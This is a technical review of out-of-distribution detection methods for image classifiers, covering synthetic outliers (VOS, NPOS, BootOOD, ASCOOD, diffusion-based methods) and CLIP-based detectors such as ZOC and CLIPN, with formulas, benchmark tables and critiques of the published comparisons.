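The GAN method also used more outside data than its design suggests. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Lee and colleagues tuned the classifier and the GAN separately for each test, using samples of that test's OOD images. Anyone with such samples could train on them directly.

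### Outliers as feature vectors

A classifier's last layer works on a feature vector of a few hundred numbers, which is much easier to generate than a convincing image. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) used this shortcut in *VOS*, short for virtual outlier synthesis. They assume that the feature vectors of each class follow a normal distribution. Training goes as follows:

1. Run ID images through the network and store recent feature vectors for each class.
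2. Compute the mean $\mu_k$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes.
3. For each class, draw many vectors from the normal distribution with that mean and covariance, and keep those with the lowest density.
4. Pass each kept vector $v$ through the last layer to get its logits and its energy $E(v)$.
5. Update the network with the ordinary loss plus a penalty that trains energy to separate ID images from the made-up vectors.

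With $m$ features, step 3 selects outliers from the region where

$$\frac{1}{(2\pi)^{m/2}|\Sigma|^{1/2}}\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}(v-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(v-\mu_k)\Big) < \epsilon$$

for a small threshold $\epsilon$. The penalty in step 5 is a two-way classification loss. If $s(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ and $\theta$ is a trainable scale, it is

$$L_{\text{VOS}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{v}\big[\log s(\theta E(v))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log\big(1-s(\theta E(x))\big)\big]$$

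so training raises the energy of the outliers and lowers that of ID images.

If the features are normally distributed, the outliers that VOS trains the network to reject may hardly differ from the features of ID images. The published settings keep the least likely of 10,000 draws. With a single feature, that draw would lie about 4 standard deviations from the class mean, where ID inputs almost never fall. But with 512 features, small deviations in many directions add up, so an ordinary draw already lies about 22.6 standard deviations from the mean, and the least likely of 10,000 lies at about 25.4, only 12% further out.

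*Non-parametric Outlier Synthesis*, or NPOS (Tao, Du and colleagues, 2023), drops the assumption that the ID vectors are normally distributed. It finds the ID vectors furthest from their nearest neighbours, adds random noise to them, and keeps the new vectors furthest from all the ID vectors. The outliers therefore surround the ID data whatever its shape.

Two other teams have since run both methods and compared them, Regmi in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* and Gao, He and Pu (2024) in *Enhancing OOD Detection Using Latent Diffusion*. Their OOD test sets differ, so the mean FPR95 figures below are comparable only within a column.

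| | Regmi, CIFAR-10 | Regmi, CIFAR-100 | Gao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Gao and colleagues, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, MSP | 29.9% | 57.5% | 26.0% | 57.9% |
| Ordinary training, energy | 38.8% | 54.8% | 23.2% | 55.8% |
| VOS | 38.1% | 53.3% | 22.2% | 60.3% |
| NPOS | 22.7% | 52.1% | 80.7% | 91.8% |

VOS trains the energy score, so it should be compared with the second row. VOS beat that row by 1.5 points or less in three of the four columns and did worse in the fourth. In tests by Gao and colleagues, it also lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy from 76.2% to 74.0%. On this evidence, switching an ordinary classifier from MSP to energy gives most of the benefit of VOS.

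Results for NPOS on CIFAR-100 conflict. Regmi measured an AUROC of 84.1%, while Gao and colleagues measured 52.2%, which is close to guessing. Different test sets can't explain the gap, because on the four sets that both teams used, Gao and colleagues measured an FPR95 of between 86% and 94%, which is too high to fit Regmi's average of 52.1% over five sets. The most likely cause is a difference in training or scoring. Such sensitivity to set-up would make NPOS a risky choice for anyone without OOD images to check it on.

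### Mixing the features of two classes

In *BootOOD*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) place outliers between classes rather than look for them at the outer edge of each class. They reason that a near-OOD image often shares features with several ID classes, as a donkey might with a horse and a deer.

BootOOD relies on neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in the training of many classifiers. The feature vectors of each class bunch tightly around the class mean, and the class means end up equally far from the overall mean and spread evenly around it. Wang and colleagues first train an ordinary classifier until it approaches this state. They then mix the features of two ID images from different classes,

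$$h_{\text{out}} = \lambda h_i + (1-\lambda)h_j, \qquad y_i \neq y_j$$

with a random proportion $\lambda$. An extra output layer, used only in training, learns to place these mixtures closer to the overall mean than ID features. A further penalty discourages them from pointing in the direction of any class.

The geometry of the class means already partly separates mixtures from ID images. With ten classes in full neural collapse, the angle between any two class means has a cosine of −1/9, so the point halfway between them is only 67% as far from the overall mean as they are. A mixture of 90% horse and 10% deer is at 89%, however, and may be nearly indistinguishable from an ordinary horse. The random proportions therefore need to favour even mixtures, or the method will train the network to reject ID images.

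Wang and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, BootOOD beats earlier detectors that use no outlier set. They describe it only as competitive with OE methods. The outliers it makes don't directly help it detect an OOD class whose features lie far from every ID class rather than between two of them.

### ASCOOD: damaging the part that matters

Regmi's own method, ASCOOD, published at CVPR 2026, returns to making outliers as whole images. It partly targets classifiers that have learned the wrong cue. If nearly every waterbird in the training photographs has water behind it, the classifier can get good accuracy by recognising water, and it will then label an empty lake "waterbird". Regmi calls such inputs spurious OOD. Training on an outlier that shows the lake without the bird would directly penalise the classifier for relying on water.

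Each training step makes outliers from the current batch of ID images:

1. For an image $x$ of class $y$, compute how the correct class's logit changes with each pixel value, $G = \partial f_y(x)/\partial x$. The largest entries should mostly fall on the bird.
2. Keep the largest entries by absolute size, usually the top 10%, and set the rest to zero. Call the result $G_{\text{inv}}$.
3. Make the outlier $x' = x + \alpha\,G_{\text{inv}}$, with $\alpha$ large enough to spoil the bird's appearance.
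4. Run $x$ and $x'$ through the network and standardise each feature vector $h$, using the mean $\mu_h$ and standard deviation $\sigma_h$ of its own entries:

$$\tilde{h} = \sigma\,\frac{h-\mu_h}{\sigma_h}$$

5. Compute the classification loss on $x$, add $\lambda$ times a loss that pushes the output on $x'$ towards uniform, and update the network.

For example, an image might have four pixel values, all 0.5, and a gradient of (2, −1.5, 0.1, 0.05). Keeping the two gradient entries largest in magnitude and setting $\alpha$ to 0.3 gives an outlier of (1.1, 0.05, 0.5, 0.5). The two background pixels are unchanged. If the network were linear, the logit for the correct class would rise by 0.3 × (4 + 2.25), or about 1.9. The classifier thus becomes more confident about an image whose subject is ruined, and training has a large error to correct.

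Subtracting the gradient would ruin the subject just as well but lower the logit, so the classifier would already be unsure and have little to learn from the result. In a test on car models, FPR95 was 40.8% with addition and 60.2% with subtraction, which was slightly worse than the 58.2% from ordinary training with MSP. On aircraft types, addition and subtraction differed by only about two points.

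Step 4 gives every feature vector the same length, $\sigma\sqrt{m-1}$, so the network can't become more confident simply by producing longer vectors. With 512 features and Regmi's $\sigma$ of 0.5, that length is 11.3. This step matters as much as the outliers. Without it, FPR95 on the car models was 54.9%, so the outliers alone improved on MSP by only three points.

Regmi gives the outlier loss as $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, u)$, but the gradient derived from it, $p_k - 1/K$, is that of $\mathrm{KL}(u \,\|\, p)$, the direction OE uses. For a confident prediction such as (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the printed formula would push the largest logit down less than half as hard as the stated gradient, so anyone who reimplements the method should check the released code.

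ASCOOD also has simpler versions. One shuffles the pixels that the gradient marks as important, another shuffles pixels chosen at random, and a third adds Gaussian noise to the whole image. The main results use different versions for different datasets, according to an appendix in an earlier version of the paper, *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection* (Regmi, 2024).

### Collected against generated outliers

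Regmi compared ASCOOD with OE and with MixOE, which blends outliers with ID images. The six tests were set up as follows.

| ID data | OOD test images | Outliers for OE and MixOE | Outliers for ASCOOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Digits, house numbers, textures, scenes | Tiny ImageNet | Randomly shuffled pixels |
| CIFAR-100 | The same | Tiny ImageNet | Shuffled important pixels |
| Waterbirds (land and water birds) | Landscapes without a bird | Photographs of cars | Gradient addition |
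| CelebA (grey or other hair) | Bald men | Photographs of cars | Gaussian noise |
| Aircraft (90 types) | 10 other types | Scenes from the SUN dataset | Gradient addition |
| Cars (150 models) | 46 other models | Scenes from the SUN dataset | Gradient addition |

In Waterbirds, the background matches the kind of bird in about 90% of training images. In CelebA, grey hair correlates with being male. FPR95 here treats OOD images as the positive class. The fourth column of figures gives the best of more than twenty other detectors that use no outlier set, chosen after seeing the results.

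| ID data | MSP | OE | MixOE | Best other without an outlier set | ASCOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 29.9% | 19.5% | 52.1% | 12.8% | 7.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.5% | 46.8% | 68.8% | 35.6% | 29.9% |
| Waterbirds | 60.4% | 33.3% | 42.1% | 31.7% | 11.4% |
| CelebA | 56.0% | 100.0% | 77.5% | 50.4% | 42.6% |
| Aircraft | 63.8% | 56.8% | 70.6% | 50.8% | 47.9% |
| Cars | 58.2% | 60.3% | 42.0% | 45.5% | 40.8% |

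ASCOOD came first in every row and lost little accuracy. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points on CIFAR-100 and rose by more than a point on both aircraft and cars. ASCOOD's lead over MixOE on cars is small. On aircraft, the results varied by about five points between runs, which is more than its lead over the next-best detector.

The outlier sets for OE were poor choices in several of the tests, which weakens the apparent reversal of the 2018 result. Photographs of cars, for example, include neither empty lakes nor bald men. A CelebA classifier can reject every car by checking for a face, without learning anything about bald men. Someone who knew about the problem with water would collect landscapes instead. Regmi's comparison shows that generated outliers can beat a badly matched outlier set, but leaves open how they would do against a good one.

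The 100.0% for OE on CelebA also overstates its failure. OE had the same figure in every run, but its AUROC was 70.2%, well above chance. Both results can occur together when more than 5% of the OOD images tie for the highest possible confidence, which happens easily when a two-class softmax rounds to exactly 1. Catching 95% of the OOD images then requires flagging every image. OE still did worse than MSP, whose AUROC was 82.5%.

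ASCOOD had other advantages besides its outliers. Only ASCOOD used the standardised features, and Regmi varied its scoring rule by the kind of data. An ablation in Regmi's earlier version kept the rest of ASCOOD but used ID images with added Gaussian noise as outliers. It reached 8.6% on CIFAR-10 and 42.6% on CIFAR-100, both lower than OE with Tiny ImageNet. Noise failed completely as an outlier set in 2018 and is unlikely to be more informative than real photographs, so much of ASCOOD's lead over OE on CIFAR probably comes from its features and scoring rule.

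On Waterbirds, the type of outlier clearly affects detection. With the same training, FPR95 was 36.5% for noise at its best setting, 13.2% for shuffling a few important pixels, and 11.4% for gradient addition. Shuffling every pixel, which also destroys the background, gave 45.2%. These results fit the method's idea that an outlier should keep the misleading background. The CelebA results fit it less well, since noise did slightly better there than gradient addition (42.6% against 46.6%).

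The CIFAR-100 average also hides a large difference between test sets. ASCOOD's FPR95 was 1.9% on iSUN and 54.3% on Places365, although both are collections of scenes. Image content can't explain such a large gap, so the detector is probably reacting to how the iSUN images were shrunk or compressed. Training on shuffled pixels would encourage this. OE's FPR95 on iSUN was 50.9%, and this one test set accounts for more than half of ASCOOD's average lead over OE.

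Finally, the choice of generator matters and is hard to make without OOD images. Gradient addition, Regmi's proposed method, gave 39.2% on CIFAR-100 at its best setting, against 29.9% for shuffled important pixels. For both CIFAR datasets, the headline results use the version and setting with the lowest error on the test sets. The weight $\lambda$ also needs care, since raising it from 1 to 10 on the car models reduced AUROC from 91.9% to 50%, the level of random guessing.

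All the ASCOOD figures come from its developer, and the results others got with VOS and NPOS are a reason to test it before relying on it. The most informative test would change only the outliers and keep the features, score and network the same. On Waterbirds, that means comparing a run that uses collected landscapes with one that uses gradient addition. A builder who already has OE code can try a simpler version in a day by using shuffled copies of the ID images as the outliers.

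### Borrowing a pre-trained image generator

Diffusion models make much more realistic images than the GANs of 2018, and a text prompt can steer them. Dream-OOD, from *Dream the Impossible* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2023), uses Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model. It first trains an image encoder on the ID data so that each image's vector matches the text vector of its class name. It then picks vectors at the edge of a class, as NPOS does, and gives them to Stable Diffusion in place of the class name's vector. For the class "horse", this produces images of things that are almost horses, and the classifier trains on these images as outliers.

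Gao and colleagues' method, OAL, stops the process earlier. It passes edge vectors from a pre-trained vision transformer to Stable Diffusion, but keeps the diffusion model's compressed internal representation instead of the finished picture. This saves computation, and OAL needs only a small number of outliers. To protect accuracy, the classifier also learns to imitate the transformer's predictions. OAL's mean FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 17.9%, the lowest in the comparison. On CIFAR-100 it was 51.3%, barely below the 52.4% of a detector that only measures the distance to the nearest ID features and trains on no outliers.

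Regmi compared Dream-OOD with ASCOOD on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, following the set-up of the Dream-OOD paper. The table also includes SCALE and CIDER, which use no outliers. SCALE rescales the features of a trained classifier, and CIDER trains the features to form compact, well-separated classes.

| FPR95 | iNaturalist (plants) | Textures | OpenImage-O (varied objects) | Average |
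|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 22.2% | 74.7% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| VOS | 21.2% | 65.0% | 36.8% | 41.0% |
| Dream-OOD | 14.5% | 60.7% | 32.7% | 36.0% |
| SCALE | 12.9% | 54.1% | 38.6% | 35.2% |
| CIDER | 24.9% | 21.8% | 46.3% | 31.0% |
| ASCOOD | 18.1% | 25.2% | 26.0% | 23.1% |

Dream-OOD improved on energy by 11 points, but SCALE did as well without generating outliers. Nearly all of ASCOOD's lead over Dream-OOD comes from textures. On the other two test sets, ASCOOD averages 22.1% and Dream-OOD 23.6%, and on SSB-Hard, a near-OOD test, their AUROC values are 83.9% and 83.3%. This is consistent with Dream-OOD generating pictures of objects, from which a detector learns little about bare surfaces, while ASCOOD spoils the subject of an image and leaves largely texture.

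Regmi argues against using diffusion models to make outliers in highly novel fields, because the models can only produce what their training covered. For tumour slides, Stable Diffusion may produce unconvincing outliers, which a detector would easily reject for the wrong reason.

### How much external data remains

Dream-OOD and OAL need no outlier set, but both depend on the captioned web images in Stable Diffusion's pre-training data.

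Whether ASCOOD avoids external data depends on the test. Regmi asks whether a method can handle fine-grained and spurious OOD inputs "without requiring any external data at all", and presents ASCOOD as the answer. For CIFAR, Regmi trained the networks from scratch, so the classifier and its outliers come from the ID images alone. But the models for the fine-grained and spurious tests, which use Waterbirds, CelebA, aircraft and car images, all started from networks pre-trained on ImageNet. ImageNet contains many photographs of birds, cars and aircraft, and a network that can already recognise a bird is less likely to rely on the water behind it.

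The shared starting point doesn't explain ASCOOD's lead over OE, since Regmi fine-tuned the competing methods in the same way. It may still help ASCOOD more. Gradient addition works only if the gradient falls on the right pixels, which requires a good classifier. Regmi says this is probably why gradient addition did poorly on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was about 77%. With ImageNet pre-training, accuracy was 90% on aircraft and 94% on cars. Repeating those two tests with networks trained from scratch would show whether the method still works when the network learns only from ID data.

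Regmi followed OpenOOD's practice of tuning the scoring rules on a validation set of OOD images, so even the CIFAR detectors used some external data before testing. A developer without external data could tune on artificial inputs instead, as Hendrycks and colleagues did for $\lambda$, but these would have to differ from the outliers used in training. Tuning ASCOOD on shuffled images, for example, would only measure how well it had learned to recognise shuffling.

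## Training a second text encoder to recognise what an image does not show

The outliers described so far were images or feature vectors that stood in for them. With CLIP, a detector can use text instead, but it needs phrases to describe unknowns that nobody can predict.

### Generating names for each image

Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP*, solved this with a text generator that proposes new names for every test image. Their method, ZOC, works as follows:

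1. CLIP's image encoder turns the image into a vector.
2. The generator produces a description from that vector, one word at a time. At each position, ZOC keeps the 35 most probable words instead of only the best one.
3. ZOC adds these words to the list of known classes, and CLIP classifies the image over the longer list as usual, giving each entry $y$ a probability $P(y \mid x)$.

If $Y_s$ is the set of known class names, the score is

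$$S(x) = 1 - \sum_{y \in Y_s} P(y \mid x)$$

which is the total probability of the generated words. High values indicate an OOD image. In one of the paper's examples, the known classes are six kinds of vehicle and animal and the image shows a boat. The generator did not produce the word "boat", but other words it produced fitted the image better than the six class names did, so the score was still high.

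To build the generator, Esmaeilpour and colleagues trained BERT-large, a pre-trained language model, for 25 epochs on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions. They used a cross-entropy loss to train it to predict each word of a caption from the image and the words before it. CLIP's encoders stayed unchanged. ZOC is zero-shot, but it uses COCO's captioned images as external data.

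The table gives AUROC for ZOC and two other detectors built on CLIP. CAC fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder on labelled ID images so that the images of each class cluster around a fixed centre.

| Known classes | Unknown classes | CLIP with MSP | CLIP with CAC | ZOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 from CIFAR-10 | The other 4 | 88.0% | 89.3% | 93.0% |
| 4 vehicles from CIFAR-10 | 10 animals from CIFAR-100 | 94.9% | 96.5% | 97.8% |
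| 4 vehicles from CIFAR-10 | 50 animals from CIFAR-100 | 95.0% | 95.8% | 97.6% |
| 20 from CIFAR-100 | The other 80 | 78.1% | 83.5% | 82.1% |
| 20 from Tiny ImageNet | The other 180 | 80.4% | 84.6% | 84.6% |

ZOC beat MSP in every row, so the generated words improved detection beyond what CLIP achieved without them. ZOC beat CAC only on the tasks with four or six known classes, and it matched CAC or scored slightly lower on those with 20.

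Larger class lists cause several problems for ZOC. Ming and colleagues point out that many of ImageNet's thousand categories do not appear in COCO, so a generator trained on COCO lacks suitable words for them. The generated words can also repeat or nearly repeat a known class, which is hard to avoid when there are a thousand classes. For an image of a bird in a tree, the generator may propose "bird" and "tree" when "bird" is already a known class. The two copies of "bird" then split the probability, and ZOC's score rises to about 0.5 for an ordinary ID image. Deleting exact repeats fixes this case but not near-synonyms. In one of ZOC's errors on Tiny ImageNet, the word "coffee" raised the score of an image from the known class "espresso".

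ZOC is also slow because it has to generate a description and encode a new list of words for every image, whereas MCM encodes its class names only once.

Ming and colleagues built an improved version of ZOC with a better caption generator and a filter for repeated names. With only 20 known classes, MCM still beat it on every OOD test set. However, their version took its candidate names from the nouns in a single caption, while Esmaeilpour and colleagues had collected many words per position because one good caption offers too little variety. The comparison shows that captions alone are a poor source of names, but it does not directly test ZOC.

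### CLIP and the word "no"

A detector can also build the competing phrases from the known class names. For example, it could check whether an image fits "a photo without a horse" better than "a photo of a horse". This needs no generator, and the list of texts is at most twice as long as the list of classes.

Ordinary CLIP is bad at recognising what an image does not show. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) put "the opposite of" in front of each class name and used the resulting phrases as competing labels. AUROC was 71.9% with CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD, and 61.4% with the two reversed. They considered this unimpressive even compared with a detector that used only the class names.

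Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection*, found the same weakness with "no". They compared CIFAR-10's dog photographs with texts about a dog, a cat, no dog and no cat. The photographs should have matched "dog" and "no cat", but CLIP's similarity scores for all four kinds of text overlapped. This is probably because captions on the web seldom mention what is missing from a picture. During training, "without" therefore helped CLIP match captions to images much less than "dog" did.

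### The "no" encoder and its losses

CLIPN's second text encoder starts as a copy of the original one, and training changes only the copy and its prompts. The image encoder and the original text encoder stay frozen, so together they classify images as before.

The copy receives a negated version of each caption. Wang and colleagues first wrote a pool of templates, such as "a photo without ..." and "a photo not containing ...", and drew one at random for each caption. In the better version, 16 trainable vectors replace the negative words. The encoder processes these vectors as if they were words, but training can move them to values that no English word has.

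Take a batch of $N$ images, each with its caption. Write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$, and $s^{\text{no}}_{ij}$ for its similarity to the negated caption. CLIPN turns the two into a probability that the negated caption is the right one:

$$p^{\text{no}}_{ij} = \frac{e^{s^{\text{no}}_{ij}/\tau}}{e^{s_{ij}/\tau} + e^{s^{\text{no}}_{ij}/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ is trainable. For a given $\tau$, the "no" probability depends only on the difference between the image's similarities to the two texts. If $\tau$ were 0.01, an image with a similarity of 0.25 to "a horse" and 0.23 to "no horse" would have a "no" probability of 0.12.

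The image-text loss uses each caption in two ways. An image's own caption describes something in the image, so its negation is false. Another image's caption usually describes something that is not there, so its negation is true. The loss is

$$L_{\text{image-text}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\big(1-p^{\text{no}}_{ii}\big) - \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j\neq i}\log p^{\text{no}}_{ij}$$

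The text-text loss pushes each caption and its negation apart. If $g_i$ and $g^{\text{no}}_i$ are their vectors, both of length 1, it is

$$L_{\text{text-text}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(2 - \|g_i - g^{\text{no}}_i\|\big)$$

The smallest possible loss is zero, because two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, when they point in opposite directions. The paper's printed formula has the 2 outside the sum and does not reach zero, but the two differ only by a constant, so training is identical. The full objective adds the two losses.

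The text-text loss cannot get close to zero in a useful model. If $g^{\text{no}}$ pointed exactly opposite to $g$, every "no" similarity would be the negative of the ordinary one. CLIP's similarities are usually positive, and Ming and colleagues mostly saw values between 0.1 and 0.3. An unrelated caption with a similarity of 0.15 would then have a "no" similarity of −0.15, and the model would treat the negated caption as false although it is true. The image-text loss prevents this, so training settles on a compromise between the two losses.

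### Why training needs many varied captions

Wang and colleagues trained the "no" encoder for ten epochs on CC-3M, about three million captioned images from the web, in batches of 2,048. Each image in a batch has one false negation and 2,047 true ones, which gives about 4.2 million true negations per batch that nobody has to write or label.

A small, uniform collection would not work as well. Suppose a builder used only photographs of ten animals, in equal numbers and captioned with the class name. About a tenth of the negations that the loss treats as true would be false, because whenever a batch contained two horse photographs, the loss would treat "no horse" as true of both. This alone would do limited harm, raising the best "no" probability for a horse photograph and the text "horse" from 0 to only 0.09. The narrow coverage would do more harm, because the encoder would learn that "no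 horse" fits cats and deer but would not be taught that it also fits trucks.

CC-3M therefore serves as an outlier set for every class at once. For example, any picture without a horse is an outlier for the class "horse". This gives CLIPN two practical advantages over OE. First, CLIPN does not require removing ID images from CC-3M, since a picture of a horse is a useful example for both "horse" and "no truck". Second, the encoder can be trained once and used with any list of classes, whereas a classifier trained with OE has to be retrained when its classes change.

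Some labels are wrong even when the data is varied. A caption such as "a dog on a beach" may leave out the person holding the lead, and the encoder is then trained to treat "no person" as true of that image. Classes that captions seldom mention, such as a rare disease, will have few useful examples among three million pairs.

CLIPN's new training objective needs captioned images, but they do not have to be new to CLIP. Wang and colleagues started from a CLIP model pre-trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned images, and in principle a sample of those would have worked as well as CC-3M.

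### Two decision rules

At test time, CLIPN computes an image's ordinary class probabilities $p_j$ with a softmax over the class names, and computes the "no" probability $p^{\text{no}}_j$ separately for each class. Wang and colleagues propose two ways to combine them.

Competing-to-win takes the class with the highest probability and uses only that class's "no" text. The image counts as OOD if the "no" probability is above one half. The score for ranking images is $1 - p^{\text{no}}_j$, where $j$ is that class.

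Agreeing-to-differ uses all $C$ classes. It creates an additional, unknown class with the probability

$$p_{C+1} = 1 - \sum_{j=1}^{C}\big(1-p^{\text{no}}_j\big)\,p_j$$

and treats the image as OOD if this is larger than the highest class probability. Its ranking score is $1 - p_{C+1}$.

The rules can disagree. Suppose an image has class probabilities of 0.7 for horse and 0.3 for deer, with "no" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Competing-to-win looks at horse, finds 0.6, and rejects the image as OOD. Under agreeing-to-differ, the unknown class gets

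$$1 - (0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.3) = 0.54$$

which is less than 0.7, so the image counts as ID.

Agreeing-to-differ is useful when the top class is wrong. CLIP often confuses one dog breed with another among ImageNet's thousand classes. The "no" text for the wrong breed correctly fits the image, so competing-to-win rejects an image of a known breed. Agreeing-to-differ averages over the classes, so the correct breed also contributes to the decision.

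As a yes-or-no decision, however, agreeing-to-differ is flawed because it compares the unknown class's probability with the original class probabilities, not with the reduced ones in the sum. In the example, it compares 0.54 with 0.7 and 0.3, and the three numbers add up to 1.54. Against the reduced probabilities of 0.28 and 0.18, the unknown class's probability would have been the highest. The effect is worst for an image that closely resembles one known class, which is the case CLIPN was designed for. For example, a donkey image might have a class probability of 0.95 for horse and 0.05 for deer, with "no" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The unknown class then gets 0.88, which is below 0.95, so the rule accepts the donkey as a horse even though the "no horse" text fits the image far better than the "horse" text.

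The ranking score avoids this problem. The donkey scores 0.12, so any sensible threshold would reject it. Wang and colleagues call both rules threshold-free, but they computed AUROC and FPR95 from the ranking scores. The results below are therefore for a detector with a threshold set on ID images, which is how a builder should use CLIPN.

The only evidence for the threshold-free version is a count of wrongly accepted OOD images, with CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD. Agreeing-to-differ accepted 45, while MSP accepted between 171 (at a threshold of 0.9) and 666 (at 0.5). This is weak evidence without a count of the ID images each method rejected, because MSP would also have accepted fewer OOD images at a stricter threshold.

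### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR

The main test used ImageNet's thousand classes as ID data and a ViT-B-16 image encoder. Each cell gives AUROC and then FPR95, both in percent, with ID images as the positive class. MaxLogit scores an image by its largest similarity to any class name.

| Detector | iNaturalist (plants) | SUN (scenes) | Textures | Places (scenes) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
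| MSP | 77.7 / 74.6 | 74.0 / 77.0 | 74.8 / 73.7 | 72.2 / 79.7 | 74.7 / 76.2 |
| MaxLogit | 88.0 / 60.9 | 91.2 / 44.8 | 88.6 / 48.7 | 87.5 / 55.5 | 88.8 / 52.5 |
| MCM | 94.6 / 30.9 | 92.6 / 37.6 | 86.1 / 57.8 | 89.8 / 44.7 | 90.8 / 42.7 |
| CLIPN, competing-to-win | 90.9 / 28.6 | 89.4 / 31.6 | 78.3 / 56.6 | 86.9 / 37.6 | 86.4 / 38.6 |
| CLIPN, agreeing-to-differ | 95.3 / 23.9 | 93.9 / 26.2 | 90.9 / 40.8 | 92.3 / 33.5 | 93.1 / 31.1 |

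CLIPN with agreeing-to-differ performed best on all four test sets. Competing-to-win had a lower FPR95 than MCM but also a lower AUROC, so the OOD images it missed tended to score higher among the ID images. With a coarser image encoder, ViT-B-32, agreeing-to-differ reached 90.53% AUROC and 40.07% FPR95, compared with 85.59% and 63.32% for MaxLogit.

Each part of the method helped in the ablations. Adding the text-text loss raised average AUROC from 91.0% to 93.1%. Replacing handwritten "no" prompts with trainable ones raised it from 91.5% to 93.1% with agreeing-to-differ and from 81.1% to 86.4% with competing-to-win, although handwritten prompts did slightly better on textures with agreeing-to-differ. Wang and colleagues did not vary the amount or variety of the captioned data, so it is unclear whether 300,000 pairs would have been enough.

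These four test sets mostly measure far-OOD detection. Miyai and colleagues warn that the sets' content is different enough from ImageNet's to make the task easy. The suite also has errors. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) reports a Places image that duplicates one in ImageNet.

The CIFAR tests include near-OOD inputs. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD, CLIPN had an AUROC of 88.1% and an FPR95 of 48.0%, compared with 85.2% and 57.6% for MaxLogit. The classifiers that Bitterwolf and colleagues trained on outliers had FPR95s above 84% on this pair, but most of the difference is probably because they had no CLIP pre-training.

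Wang and colleagues also repeated ZOC's tests on splits of a single dataset. The two teams used different CLIP weights, so it is fairer to compare each method's gain over MSP on the same weights.

| | MSP to ZOC | MSP to CLIPN |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 known classes | 88.0% to 93.0% | 85.6% to 90.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 known classes | 78.1% to 82.1% | 74.8% to 82.5% |

The gains are about equal on CIFAR-10, but CLIPN's is nearly twice as large on CIFAR-100. CLIPN's advantage is that it also works with a thousand classes, since its results on small tasks alone would not be a strong reason to prefer it.

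### An unequal comparison with MCM

The ImageNet comparison between CLIPN and MCM has the same problem, because the two detectors use different CLIP weights. Wang and colleagues took MCM's figures from the MCM paper, where Ming and colleagues had used OpenAI's weights. CLIPN and the other detectors in the table used weights trained on LAION-2B. The two CLIP models have the same architecture but different pre-training data.

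Both teams tested MaxLogit, so its results give an idea of how much this could matter. Ming and colleagues ran it as MCM without the softmax. The figures are averages over the same four test sets.

| Score | OpenAI weights (Ming and colleagues) | LAION weights (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| MaxLogit | 83.59% AUROC, 69.08% FPR95 | 88.82% AUROC, 52.49% FPR95 |
| MCM | 90.77% AUROC, 42.74% FPR95 | Not reported |
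| CLIPN, agreeing-to-differ | Not reported | 93.10% AUROC, 31.10% FPR95 |

MaxLogit's AUROC was 5.2 points higher in the second column, more than twice CLIPN's lead over MCM. Part of that may come from prompts, since Wang and colleagues combined several per class, while MCM's figures come from a single one. When Ming and colleagues combined five prompts on a larger CLIP model, MCM's FPR95 fell from 38.2% to 35.2%.

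Other evidence points the opposite way. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) compares many CLIP models scored with MCM, and finds that those trained on OpenAI's data detect OOD images better than LAION-trained models with equal ID accuracy. An earlier version, *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024), limits this finding to three of its five OOD scenarios. MCM might therefore do better or worse on CLIPN's weights, so CLIPN's true lead could be larger or smaller than 2.3 points. Finding out requires no training, because MCM is MSP with a temperature of 1, and Wang and colleagues had already run MSP on the LAION weights.

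There is still good reason to expect "no" texts to help, because they give each class a similarity to compare against, which MCM lacks. De la Jara and colleagues divide the evidence in CLIP's similarities into level and sharpness. Level is how similar the image is to its best-matching class name, and sharpness is how far that similarity stands above the average over all the names. MCM measures only sharpness, because its softmax discards the level. Suppose two images have similarities of (0.30, 0.22, 0.20) and (0.22, 0.14, 0.12) to horse, dog and cat. MCM gives them equal scores. If both have a similarity of 0.26 to "no horse" and $\tau$ is 0.01, the "no" probability for horse is 0.02 for the first image and 0.98 for the second.

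A builder may be able to get some of this gain without a second encoder. De la Jara and colleagues rank a new image's detector score, level and sharpness against those of unlabelled ID images, and keep the lowest of the three percentiles. In their tests, this lowered MCM's average FPR95 from 42.6% to 30.5%. These figures are close to CLIPN's improvement on ImageNet, but they come from different tests. Running both methods on the same weights and images would show how much of CLIPN's gain depends on its captioned data.

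### A later re-test

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Positive and Negative Prompt Supervision Using Large Language Models* (2025) compares CLIPN with other methods, apparently with CIFAR-100 as ID data. Each cell again gives AUROC and FPR95.

| OOD images | Energy | MCM | CLIPN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.0 / 59.2 | 83.1 / 78.4 | 88.7 / 50.7 |
| House numbers | 88.2 / 72.5 | 90.0 / 64.5 | 88.2 / 71.7 |
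| Textures | 80.4 / 65.6 | 73.6 / 90.3 | 90.9 / 37.7 |
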